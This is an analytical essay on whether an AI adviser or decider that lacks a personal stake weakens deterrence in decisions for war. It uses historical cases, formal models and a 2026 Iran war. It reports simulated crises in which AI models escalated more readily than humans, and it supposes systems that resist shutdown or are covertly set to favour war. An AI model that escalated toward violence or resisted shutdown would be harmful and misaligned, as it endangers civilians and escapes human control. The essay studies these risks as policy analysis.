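# Deterrence without a personal stake when AI advises or decides on war

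## What a personal stake is, and where AI enters a decision for war

Suppose a president is deciding whether to order an air strike that would start a war, and an AI system has assessed the strike from the same intelligence. If the war goes badly, the president could lose office, go to prison, or be killed by the enemy or a crowd at home. None of this can happen to the AI system. Political scientists have long treated a leader's personal risk as one factor in whether states fight, though they disagree about whether it makes war more or less likely. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence and pick targets, and some scholars expect governments to use it soon in deciding whether to go to war. The question is how that decision changes when AI does some or all of the work behind it.

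### Personal stakes and national costs

A personal stake is what a decision maker personally stands to gain or lose from a war. The most obvious stake is the decision maker's own life. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, within 24 hours. Leaders can also lose their liberty, as Leopoldo Galtieri did when an Argentine military court sentenced him to prison for his handling of the 1982 Falklands war. They can lose office, as Anthony Eden did when he resigned as British prime minister less than three months after sending forces against Egypt in 1956. A war can also endanger leaders' families, and it can improve or ruin their reputations depending on whether they win, though reputation is harder to measure.

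A stake can be partial. According to O'Connor, President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both acknowledged that the war with Iran probably contributed to the Republican defeats in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Neither man was on the ballot, so both kept their offices, but they lost much of their power to act in them.

The country's losses in a war, such as dead soldiers and civilians, money, ruined cities and lost territory, are separate from the leader's own. They fall on the country whoever makes the decision, and they can be large even when the leader's are small. Saddam Hussein led Iraq to a crushing defeat in 1991 and ruled for another twelve years. A leader may grieve for the dead or weigh their deaths out of duty, but that is concern for the country's losses, and it would exist even if the leader's own position were safe.

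A stakeless decider is a person or system whose own fate does not depend on the outcome of the war. Such a decider need not be indifferent to the war's victims. A retired general whom the president telephones for advice is nearly stakeless. Engineers could build an AI system that counts every expected casualty as a reason against war, but the system would lack the further, personal reason for care that comes from having to suffer the consequences. If the software advised badly, the Pentagon could cancel the contract, and the company that sold it would bear the loss.

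### Punishment needs someone who minds it

A decision maker's private reason to avoid war matters in military strategy as well as in domestic politics. Deterrence by punishment means preventing an act by threatening harm that the other side's decision maker cares about. For example, an attacker might be able to take a province but would lose its own capital. Strategists contrast this with deterrence by denial, in which the defender persuades the attacker that the attack would fail.

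A threat of punishment works only if the attacker believes it and cares about the harm threatened. Human leaders meet the second condition so easily that people seldom state it. A ruler may care about the capital out of attachment to its people, because the ruler's children live there, or because no government would survive its destruction. An AI system with authority over the decision would have at most a designed counterpart to the first reason, namely whatever weight its makers gave to the loss of the city. Threats against the ruler in person, such as a strike on the bunker or a trial after the war, would not work on the system because the decision-maker would not be a person. Denial is less affected, since any competent forecaster, frightened or not, will rate an attack lower if it is likely to fail.

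### Analyst, adviser and decider

How far this applies depends on what the AI system is used for. In *Computer says, “war”?*, their introduction to a collection of research on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) distinguish between uses that people often confuse.

AI most commonly enters a decision for war through analysis. AI systems sift satellite images, intercepted messages and other intelligence, and their output reaches a leader indirectly, as part of a briefing. Erskine and Miller treat this as already happening. The leader may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, makes this his chief worry about nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He fears that errors in an image-recognition model, or in a language model that somebody used for background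 work, could spread through connected systems and distort the information on which a president acts. He is less troubled by the prospect of a machine launching nuclear weapons, which he considers a well-understood danger and fairly easy to forbid. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

An adviser goes further than an analyst by recommending what to do. AI in this role is usually called a decision-support system, meaning software that supplies forecasts, options or recommendations while a human makes the final choice. It might estimate how an adversary would respond to a blockade, or rank five possible replies to an attack. Erskine and Miller note that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have reportedly run early tests of systems for predicting an adversary's attacks, including the Taliban's.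 Erskine and Miller expect AI to contribute directly to decisions for war soon, and call this inevitable, because AI is already common in other kinds of decision and states fear falling behind their rivals. "Inevitable" is a strong word, since the outcome depends on what governments choose to buy. Humans would still make the final choice, but the software might displace some of the people who now stand between the raw intelligence and the president.

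Delegation means giving a system authority to act without a further human decision. The nearest real case is automated self-defence. A warship's crew can set its close-in gun to detect and fire on incoming missiles automatically, because no sailor could react in time. The human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses the settings and switches the gun on. Shooting down a missile does not start a war, but Erskine and Miller describe ways the same arrangement could. Two states' unmanned submarines or aircraft might escalate against each other without either government ordering it, or an automated system might answer a cyberattack with something the other side treats as an act of war. In these scenarios, the machine applies a rule to what it detects rather than weighing peace against war, and the war follows from how the other side interprets the result. Automated nuclear launch would be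 the extreme form of delegation.

In practice, whether an AI recommends or decides depends on how much time people have to review its recommendations. If an officer has a few seconds to approve each one, the approval may add little, even if the officer formally makes the decision. This problem has been clearest so far in the war in Iran.

### AI in the Iran war

The US military ran much of its opening attack on Iran through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-powered command and intelligence platform that grew out of Project Maven. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half, and by O'Connor's account the total had reached 13,000 after a month. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) cites The Washington Post for the first-day figure and for AI's part in it. A senior Pentagon official said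 that US forces had also used Grok, a general-purpose language model made by Elon Musk's xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026).

On the first day a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its inquiry. Press reports, in which US officials confirmed American involvement, attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. How much each contributed is still unknown. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that operators have very little time to check whether a proposed target is legitimate. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, instead emphasized false assumptions that nobody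 challenged, which in his experience often led to such deaths. He said AI that copies existing procedures will repeat the error faster.

All this concerns how a war was fought after it had begun. Erskine and Miller stress the difference between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war-room. In O'Connor's account, Trump ordered the attack, and the automated systems helped those who carried it out. Maven gave advice on targets, and the accounts of its use do not show any AI system recommending the war itself.

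AI used for targeting can still affect the decision for war indirectly. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory, which the targeting systems do not assess. By July the head of US Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. If a president takes a long target list as a sign that a war will be short, AI has affected the decision to fight without anyone asking it for advice on whether to do so.

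### The rules in late 2026

The written rules focus on delegating decisions to AI, mostly decisions about nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed in a non-binding statement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later Biden signed the US defence act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 of the act states a policy, weaker than an outright ban, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

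Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it leaves out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. For other weapons, it keeps the Pentagon's existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has never been clearly defined. It tries to make that standard more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the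 House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still the committee's draft.

Washington and Beijing also agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi reached an understanding that goes beyond nuclear weapons. The evidence for it is an interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He said both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human ...", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how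 this would work, as Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted a week later. Bessent's statement doesn't define "major" or specify who the human must be. That person could be a president or a duty officer, who would face very different personal risks from losing a war.

Advice and analysis get much less attention in these texts, although an older commitment covered them. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The paper does not mention AI. Shanahan points out that the State Department included similar wording in a draft declaration on military AI but dropped it from the final version.

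Observers differ on how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems or formal decision procedures. A year later, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI tools into those systems. The year between them may explain part of the difference. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, is also describing tools that process information faster for human commanders, which is analysis and advice. He does not report that any state has given AI the authority to launch, but he complains that the principle of a "human in the loop" has no agreed definition and no means of holding anyone to account.

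### A simple model

The following calculation illustrates how a personal stake can affect a decision. Its numbers are invented, and no one has estimated them from real wars.

Take peace as the baseline, worth zero to the country. Let p be the chance of victory, V the value of winning, D the loss from defeat and C the cost of fighting, which the country pays either way. The country's expected value of war is then

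pV − (1 − p)D − C

The leader cares about this sum and about one thing more. Let K be the size of the punishment the leader would suffer personally, whether prison, exile or death. If there is peace, the leader still suffers it with probability q, because leaders fall for many reasons. If there is war, suppose that the leader suffers it only after a defeat, and always then, so that the probability is 1 − p. War therefore changes the leader's expected punishment from qK to (1 − p)K, and the leader adds to the country's sum a private term of

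K(q − (1 − p))

Now let V = 10, D = 10, C = 1 and p = 0.6. The country's value is 6 − 4 − 1 = +1, so the war is slightly worthwhile for the country. Let the leader be fairly secure in peacetime, with q = 0.1, and let K = 4. The private term is 4 × (0.1 − 0.4) = −1.2, which brings the leader's total to −0.2, so the leader doesn't fight. A decider with no personal stake (K = 0) but the same forecast and national costs has a total of +1, and so fights.

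With these numbers, the stakeless decider goes to war whenever the chance of victory is above 55 per cent, while the leader requires almost 61 per cent. Threatening the stakeless decider personally would have no effect, so to deter it at p = 0.6 an adversary would have to add more than 1 to the cost of fighting or more than 2.5 to the loss from defeat.

By the country's own accounts the war was worth +1, and the leader's fear gave up that gain, so the example does not plainly favour human caution. The case for the fear has to come from outside those accounts. They may leave out the people on the other side. The forecast may also be wrong, since p is only an estimate and estimates made before wars are often too hopeful. If the true chance of victory were 52 per cent and the forecast were still 60, the stakeless decider would start a war worth −0.6 to its own country, while the leader's private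 term would provide a rather small margin for error and keep the leader out.

The model also makes some unrealistic assumptions. Real leaders sometimes survive defeat or fall after a victory, and few weigh the country's interest as fully as the model's leader does. The private term is negative only because defeat (0.4) is more likely than punishment in peacetime (q = 0.1). For a leader who expects to fall even without a war, q is high and the term can favour war.

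Much of the argument about AI and war depends on that sign. People who fear a stakeless decider assume that the term is usually negative, so setting K to zero would remove a restraint on going to war. Those who blame wars on rulers' private interests think it is positive often enough that setting K to zero would remove a motive. Others reply that K does not go to zero while a human still gives the order. They think the term stays in the leader's sum, with a sign that depends on the leader's situation, and AI changes how much it counts, for instance by giving the leader a more confident estimate of p or something else to blame for a defeat.

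## The view that a decider with nothing to lose is less restrained

The worry about people who can start wars without losing anything themselves is much older than AI. Kant gave it its best-known form in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), writing about kings. During the Cold War, critics of nuclear planning had similar worries about presidents, and several writers have since extended them to AI. They disagree about what the decider lacks.

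### Kant on who decides and who pays

In a republic, by which Kant means a representative government with separate executive and legislative powers, war needs the citizens' consent. Kant expects them to be "very cautious in commencing such a poor game", because they would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and take on a debt they could never clear. He contrasts them with a ruler who owns the country rather than being one of its citizens. War takes away none of this ruler's pleasures of the table, the hunt or the country house, so he can start one for trivial reasons, "as on a pleasure party", and leave the diplomats to find a justification.

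Kant starts from the fact that war places heavy burdens on somebody, and assumes that people give more weight to burdens they will bear themselves than to those that fall on others. In a republic, the people who decide on war also bear its burdens, so they take them fully into account, whereas a ruler whose subjects will bear them hardly considers them. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about how people weigh burdens, which Kant treats as obvious and does not defend.

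Kant is concerned more with who bears the burdens of war than with who is afraid. Of the burdens he lists for citizens, only fighting puts lives at risk, and the rest are taxes, repairs and debt. Later in the essay he complains that a sovereign can send thousands to their deaths without facing any danger personally. A footnote tells of a Bulgarian prince who, when a Greek emperor offered to settle their quarrel by a duel, answered that a smith who has tongs does not pick hot iron out of the fire by hand. But Kant's remedy is to give the citizens who bear the burdens a say in the decision, and he does not propose to put rulers in danger. A government could take advice from an AI system and still satisfy him if the citizens' representatives had to consent to the war.

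Kant's king also differs from a decider with no personal stake because war can bring him territory and glory. He has a private reason to fight and none to refrain, while an AI system has no private reason to do either. In the model given earlier, the king's private term would be positive and the system's would be zero. Kant's argument shows why a decider who can only gain from war is dangerous, but a further argument is needed to show the same of a decider with nothing to gain or lose.

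Events in Kant's own decade do not fit his scheme well. In April 1792 Louis XVI proposed war against Austria, and France's elected assembly showed little caution, approving it with only seven deputies opposed. The war went badly, a crowd overthrew the king in August, and the revolutionaries guillotined him the following January. Kant could answer that France was still a monarchy and that most of the people who would bear the war's burdens had no vote. The example still counts against his claim that rulers lose nothing by war.

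### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who studied negotiation, thought presidents were too far from the killing. He flew weather reconnaissance in the Second World War, and Harvard Magazine quotes him saying that losing his roommate and some of his best friends in war convinced him that people needed a better way to deal with their differences. He published a proposal to address this distance in the March 1981 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A blog post about the proposal, *Presidential murder as a deterrent to nuclear war*, quotes him describing his target as "the problem of distancing".

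*The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes Fisher's proposal at length. Fisher begins with the young officer who follows the president carrying a case that holds the nuclear codes. He imagines the president in a staff meeting, treating nuclear war as an abstract question and approving a numbered war plan in jargon that obscures its meaning. Fisher suggests putting the code in a small capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would stay near the president and carry a heavy butcher knife. To launch nuclear weapons, the president would first have to kill the volunteer by hand and cut out the code. Fisher has the president say, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die." In Fisher's account, the president would have to look at someone and understand what an innocent death is, with blood on the White House carpet.

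Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They told him having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment and that the president "might never push the button".

Fisher's scheme never puts the president in danger, and the volunteer's death would hardly change a death toll of tens of millions. A president who already felt the full horror of those deaths would learn nothing new from killing the volunteer. Fisher must therefore have thought that presidents do not feel it, and that killing someone at arm's length would make them do so. His friends' objection has some merit, because a person may be unable to stab an innocent volunteer even when the launch is justified, and an enemy who knew this might doubt that the president would retaliate. No government has tried the scheme, so it is evidence only of what Fisher and his friends expected of presidents.

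Owen Chamberlain, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, proposed a different remedy in a letter from the mid-1980s that Wellerstein found in Chamberlain's papers. The 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would send a family member to live in the other. Chamberlain admitted that this was a gimmick, but it would have given leaders a personal stake, which Fisher's scheme does not. Wellerstein describes the problem as moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else would suffer the consequences. A leader whose family has a place in a bunker under a mountain is risking other people's lives, though Wellerstein adds that the bunker won't have room for everyone the leader loves.

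Chamberlain's scheme would not restrain an AI system, which has no relatives to send. Fisher's could still restrain a president who took an AI's advice, provided the president had to act in person. If the government had delegated the launch to the AI, nobody would have to pick up the knife. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) makes a broader form of Fisher's complaint, that AI widens the "psychological and moral distance" between those who use destructive power and those who suffer it.

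### The argument from self-preservation

The most direct statement of this view about AI is *The danger of AI in war* (2024), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. It cites simulated crises in which AI models escalated more readily than humans, and argues that they did so because AI "is not bound to the core of human instincts, self-preservation". Humans fight to survive, it argues, but the desire to survive also "opens the door for diplomacy and conflict resolution", because a side that wants to live has a reason to stop and bargain. The article expresses doubt that AI can handle such negotiations in line with human values.

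The simulations alone cannot establish that explanation. A model might escalate because it has learned from texts full of wars or because it has misread its instructions. Human players in a war game are in no danger either. They do bring habits formed in a life in which they can be hurt, and the article may mean this, but it is a weaker claim than saying that fear restrained them. Even a system that tried to avoid being switched off would have a stake in peace only if war or defeat made a shutdown more likely.

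A later commentary from RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, attributed the missing restraint to a lack of understanding, warning that AI "cannot comprehend the consequences of a nuclear Armageddon". This is doubtful in the ordinary sense of "comprehend", since current models can describe blast, fallout and famine in detail. The claim is stronger if comprehending these things requires being able to suffer or dread them. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarizes a paper by the political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who agree that AI cannot experience fear or trust but see some value in an unemotional perspective. They want AI to complement human judgment in a nuclear crisis, not replace it.

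Kritski and Almeida defend fear by drawing on the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued in 1979 that people who imagine the worst results of a technology see more clearly what they must protect. They use this to explain how societies come to regulate dangerous things, as they did with nuclear arms control and the 1972 convention against biological weapons. The fear they describe is a public fear about what might happen to humanity, and people who are completely safe themselves could feel it. Their argument therefore gives little support to the idea that a decider must be in danger.

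Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, worries more about leaders losing humility than losing fear. He wants them to have a "tragic sensibility", an acceptance that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that ambition in war is dangerous. He expects AI to weaken this sensibility by turning the decision into a technical exercise. His example is the NATO intervention in Libya in 2011. A good enough system would have confirmed that NATO would win quickly, which was never in doubt, and might have drawn attention away from what would happen to the country afterwards. Renic also concedes that leaders have often overestimated their chances, and he lists fear, alongside revenge, love and frustration, among the emotions that have driven states into unwise wars.

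### What Kennedy and Khrushchev feared

RSIS cites the Cuban Missile Crisis, as do Holmes and Wheeler, as a case in which frightened humans stepped back from war. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President John F. Kennedy announced a naval blockade. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade the island. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. A nuclear war could have killed both men, so if fear for oneself is what restrains leaders, this crisis should show its effect.

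Much of what we know Khrushchev said about his fear comes from Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between Khrushchev, Kennedy and Pope John XXIII. According to Cousins (1977), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev said he had asked his military advisers whether they could assure him that holding firm would not kill 500 million people. He said they looked at him as though he were mad or a traitor, and were more worried that the Chinese or the Albanians would accuse Moscow of weakness. Khrushchev then asked Cousins what good it would have done him "in the last hour of my life" to know that Soviet honour was intact while the Soviet Union and the United States lay in ruins.

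That phrase is the only one in the account that refers to Khrushchev's own death, and even there he was asking what national honour would be worth amid the ruins. Cousins told the story again in a television interview, American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins* (1986). In this version Khrushchev had nightmares about how close the two sides had come, and spoke of his "terrible responsibility" for a decision that might have destroyed "my country and your country".

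Kennedy spoke similarly. In his televised address on 22 October, he warned of a war in which even the fruits of victory would be "ashes in our mouth". Cousins recalled him saying that nuclear weapons were a mandate to find another way to stay secure and free. But Cousins also believed that Kennedy was prepared to go to nuclear war if the missiles stayed in Cuba. If Cousins was right, dread made Kennedy look for a way to avoid nuclear war but did not make him rule it out.

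These statements are weak evidence about private feelings. Cousins was recalling translated conversations many years later, and a leader who feared for his own life would have had little reason to tell an American editor. Comparing people who faced the same danger is more revealing. Khrushchev's advisers could have died in the same war, and by his account they urged him to stand firm. An officer on the Soviet submarine B-59 later recalled that, while American destroyers were harassing it near Cuba, the captain wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped to calm him. Other veterans dispute the details, but if the story is true, the two men reacted to the same danger in opposite ways.

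Archival evidence suggests that Khrushchev's caution predated the crisis. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko 2018) traces it to the mid-1950s. In April 1954 he received an article by the physicist Igor Kurchatov warning that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the warring states. He telephoned for an explanation, and Kurchatov told him that the article understated the danger. After the Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, its leaders went from assuming that capitalists would die in a nuclear war to assuming that "we'll all die". That "we" includes the leaders themselves, so it is hard to separate their fear for themselves from their fear for the country. Khrushchev's son wrote in American Heritage that his father's four years in the Second World War also made him cautious.

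Khrushchev's fear of nuclear war influenced him when war seemed close, but it did not keep him from provoking crises. As Craig and Radchenko stress, he threatened the West over Berlin and then put missiles in Cuba while convinced that a nuclear war must never happen.

### Caring about other people's deaths

The main objection to this view is that caution may come from caring about other people's deaths, which doesn't require being in danger oneself. The prospect of 500 million dead would have given Khrushchev a reason to withdraw the missiles even if he had been certain to survive. Fisher's president is safe and still hesitates. If concern for others can restrain a person who is safe, an AI system built to count deaths as a loss could also be restrained. In the earlier model, the decider with no stake went to war for a gain of 1, and enemy deaths counted for nothing. It would have refused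 if its designers had counted those deaths as a loss greater than 1.

Defenders of the view can reply that care of this kind is harder to verify in a machine than fear is in a leader. An adversary already knows much about what people fear, and can see that a leader lives in the capital and has children there. It cannot see how much weight another government's software gives to human lives, and that government could change the weight overnight. The Strategist adds that even developers often cannot explain why a system reached a decision, so the government that owns the system may be unsure too.

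The difference is smaller than the reply implies. Outsiders can misjudge a leader's fear, especially if the leader has a good bunker or cares more about honour than survival, as Khrushchev thought his advisers did. Engineers can also run an AI system through thousands of invented crises, which nobody can do with a president. But a system may behave well in an exercise and differently in a real war, and a rival government would probably not have access to the tests, so it would have to take the owner's word for how much the system cared.

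## The view that leaders' own stakes cause wars

Leaders' fear can also lead them to fight. Leaders who expect to fall from power may start a bad war, or refuse to end one, because only a victory could save them. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Other leaders are secure in power but stand to gain more from a war than their country does, or to lose less. If private motives like these cause many wars, an adviser without them could be safer.

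### Why a losing leader fights on

The best-known formal account is Downs and Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). A head of state sees intelligence that voters do not, so voters cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible when the leader made it. Instead, they keep or dismiss the leader based on how the war turned out. The threat of dismissal discourages reckless leaders from starting wars they will probably lose, but voters will sometimes dismiss a capable leader who made the best available decision and was unlucky.

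The threat of removal does more harm once a war is going badly. If the leader makes peace on poor terms, voters will treat the terms as a failure and remove the leader. If the leader fights on and loses more heavily, voters can impose no heavier penalty. Fighting on also leaves some chance of a victory that would keep the leader in office. The leader therefore fights on, although a well-informed public would end the war, and the country bears the extra losses. Downs and Rocke conclude that the threat needed to deter reckless wars also produces this effect, so a public cannot easily deter such wars without also giving leaders a reason to prolong losing ones.

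Goemans and Fey (2008) showed in *Risky but Rational* that leaders may gamble even when the public knows everything they know. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leader will fall unless the country gets at least half of a disputed territory. A settlement would bring 40 per cent for certain, while a new offensive is equally likely to end with 20 per cent or 60. The average result is the same, but only the offensive gives the leader a chance of staying in power. A leader who could already settle for 60 per cent would have no reason to gamble. Voters may understand all this and still be unable to stop it, because they cannot bind themselves to keep a leader who settles for 40 per cent.

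Goemans and Fey illustrate the argument with Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink merchant ships without warning. In their account, Germany's political leaders were so desperate for an acceptable peace that they chose this campaign knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. The United States entered that April, Germany lost the following year, and the Kaiser fled into exile. But the German naval staff had predicted that the submarines would force Britain to make peace within about five months, before American troops could make much difference. Leaders who believed that forecast could have made the same choice without thinking of their own positions.

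### The endangered leader in numbers

The calculation used earlier for a secure leader can also describe an endangered one. Keep V = 10, D = 10, C = 1 and K = 4, but lower the chance of victory to p = 0.5 and raise the leader's risk of punishment in peacetime to q = 0.9. Then

country's value: 5 − 5 − 1 = −1

leader's private term: 4 × (0.9 − 0.5) = +1.6

leader's total: −1 + 1.6 = +0.6

The leader fights a war that a decider with no personal stake would refuse, given the same forecast and estimate of the war's value to the country. For the secure leader, with q = 0.1, the same punishment is a reason to stay out of a war worth +1 to the country.

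Harsher punishment has opposite effects on the two leaders. The following table gives the chance of victory above which each decider would choose war.

| Decider | Threshold with K = 4 | Threshold with K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure leader (q = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| Stakeless decider | 55% | 55% |
| Endangered leader (q = 0.9) | 47.5% | 42% |

Threatening leaders with prison to restrain them would therefore make secure leaders more cautious and endangered ones more reckless. With an even chance of victory and K = 4, the leader prefers war once the risk of punishment in peacetime passes 75 per cent. Historical evidence is needed to show how many real leaders are in that position and whether they act on it.

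The endangered leader correctly puts the chance of victory at 50 per cent. An adviser with no personal stake who gave the same estimate would tell the leader nothing new, and the war would go ahead. The advice could prevent the war only if the leader handed over the decision or if someone else who could stop the war saw the forecast.

Disclosure might help with the problem that Downs and Rocke describe. If voters could later read what the adviser had told the leader, they could judge the decision by what the leader knew at the time and would have less reason to punish the leader for bad luck. Goemans and Fey's result suggests that disclosure would not always be enough, because voters who knew that 40 per cent was the best available settlement might still throw out the leader who accepted it, and a leader who expected this would still gamble on war.

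### Political bias

Secure leaders can also have private reasons for war. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, measure these with a ratio called political bias, which is the leader's share of what the country would gain from a war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A ruler who would take 30 per cent of the spoils but owns only 10 per cent of the wealth at risk has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains against losses in the same proportion as the country, and counts as unbiased. Jackson and Morelli also mention gains other than money, such as personal recognition, easier re-election and benefits to friendly companies. Bias can fall below 1, for instance if a leader fears losing office after a defeat.

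War destroys wealth, so two governments that agree on the odds should be able to find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. One of Jackson and Morelli's examples shows how bias can prevent such a settlement. Two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The war would cost each of them 10, and the winner would take 40 from the loser. Each country would lose 10 on average by fighting, so an unbiased leader would pay up to 10 to avoid it.

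Now give one country a leader with bias B. This leader expects to win 20 from a war (half of 40) and to lose 30 (the cost of 10, plus half of 40), but multiplies the gains by B. The leader wants war if 20B is greater than 30, which happens when B is above 1.5. A payment for keeping the peace is also a gain, so the leader multiplies that by B too. The smallest payment that would satisfy the leader is therefore

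t = 20 − 30/B

The price of peace is 5 with a bias of 2 and 10 with a bias of 3, which is the most an unbiased opponent will pay. If the bias is any higher, no payment suits both sides, so they fight, even though neither has misjudged the other's strength and the war leaves the two countries 20 poorer in total.

In this model, two unbiased leaders can always strike a bargain if the one who receives the payment can commit to keeping the peace afterwards. Without that commitment, even unbiased leaders may fight, because a payment can strengthen the country that receives it and make an attack more attractive. Two rival governments with unbiased advisers could therefore still go to war if they could not enforce a settlement.

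A system with no stake in a war is not automatically unbiased in Jackson and Morelli's sense. Its share of the gains and its share of the losses would both be zero, so the ratio between them, which is their measure of bias, would be undefined. Its designers would decide how it weighs gains against losses, and they could give it the equivalent of a bias of 1, which is unbiased, or a bias of 3.

### Why a government might want a hawkish machine

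A government that cares only about its own citizens may prefer the biased version. Jackson and Morelli asked what kind of leader an ordinary, unbiased citizen would choose. The citizen always does best with an unbiased leader if countries cannot pay each other to keep the peace, but may do better with one biased towards war if they can. In the example above, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased rival without fighting. If both countries choose such leaders, they fight and lose 10 each on average. Jackson and Morelli find that in the peaceful outcomes at least one side picks a leader biased towards war. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends their model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, reaches the stronger result that a country able to select its leader will always select a biased one.

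The strategy is dangerous because governments choose leaders before they know what crises those leaders will face. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, the winner's spoils may turn out to be 60 instead of 40. The leader with a bias of 3, chosen to extract concessions, would then need a payment of almost 17 to stay at peace, but the rival would still offer no more than 10, so the two sides would go to war.

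A government choosing a machine would face the same temptation. If it installed an unbiased system, it would give up the chance to extract concessions and might have to make them to a rival with a more aggressive system. It would therefore have a reason to set the system's bias as high as it could without provoking a war. Engineers could adjust that bias far more precisely than voters can choose a politician's temperament. Two governments that agreed to use unbiased systems would each have a motive to cheat.

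However, hawkishness wins concessions only if the other side knows about it and believes it will last. If a rival cannot verify how much weight a government's software gives to human lives, it cannot verify how hawkish the software is either. A hidden bias towards war would make war more likely without winning any concessions.

### The case for detached advice

Human advisers also have careers and lives to protect, while an AI system in their place would have no job to lose. On 21 February 2022, three days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, President Vladimir Putin questioned his security council on television about recognizing two breakaway Ukrainian regions as independent states. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered that Western governments could be given a last chance. Putin told him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin declared his support for recognition.

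The political scientists Wheeler and Holmes think AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis understand a frightened enemy. In a policy brief in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine 2025), they recommend "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause it. They suggest that AI could search historical records and current intelligence for patterns that human analysts might miss. They support this with thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a real attack. Thought experiments can show how such advice might have been useful, but not that a leader would have followed it. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying too much on AI could depersonalize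 diplomacy, since trust often grows out of face-to-face meetings.

The philosopher Karina Vold makes a broader case for machine assistance, arguing in *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* (2024) that AI can improve the memory, planning and understanding of other minds that leaders need when they decide whether to use force. In a later article, Vold considers how military commanders make such judgments and where AI could assist them, concentrating on the opportunities but also acknowledging the risks. In a brief for Erskine's report, Vold points out that a tool can become so much a part of its user's thinking that changing the tool changes how the user thinks. Vold therefore wants governments to monitor these systems continually, even those that cannot act on their own.

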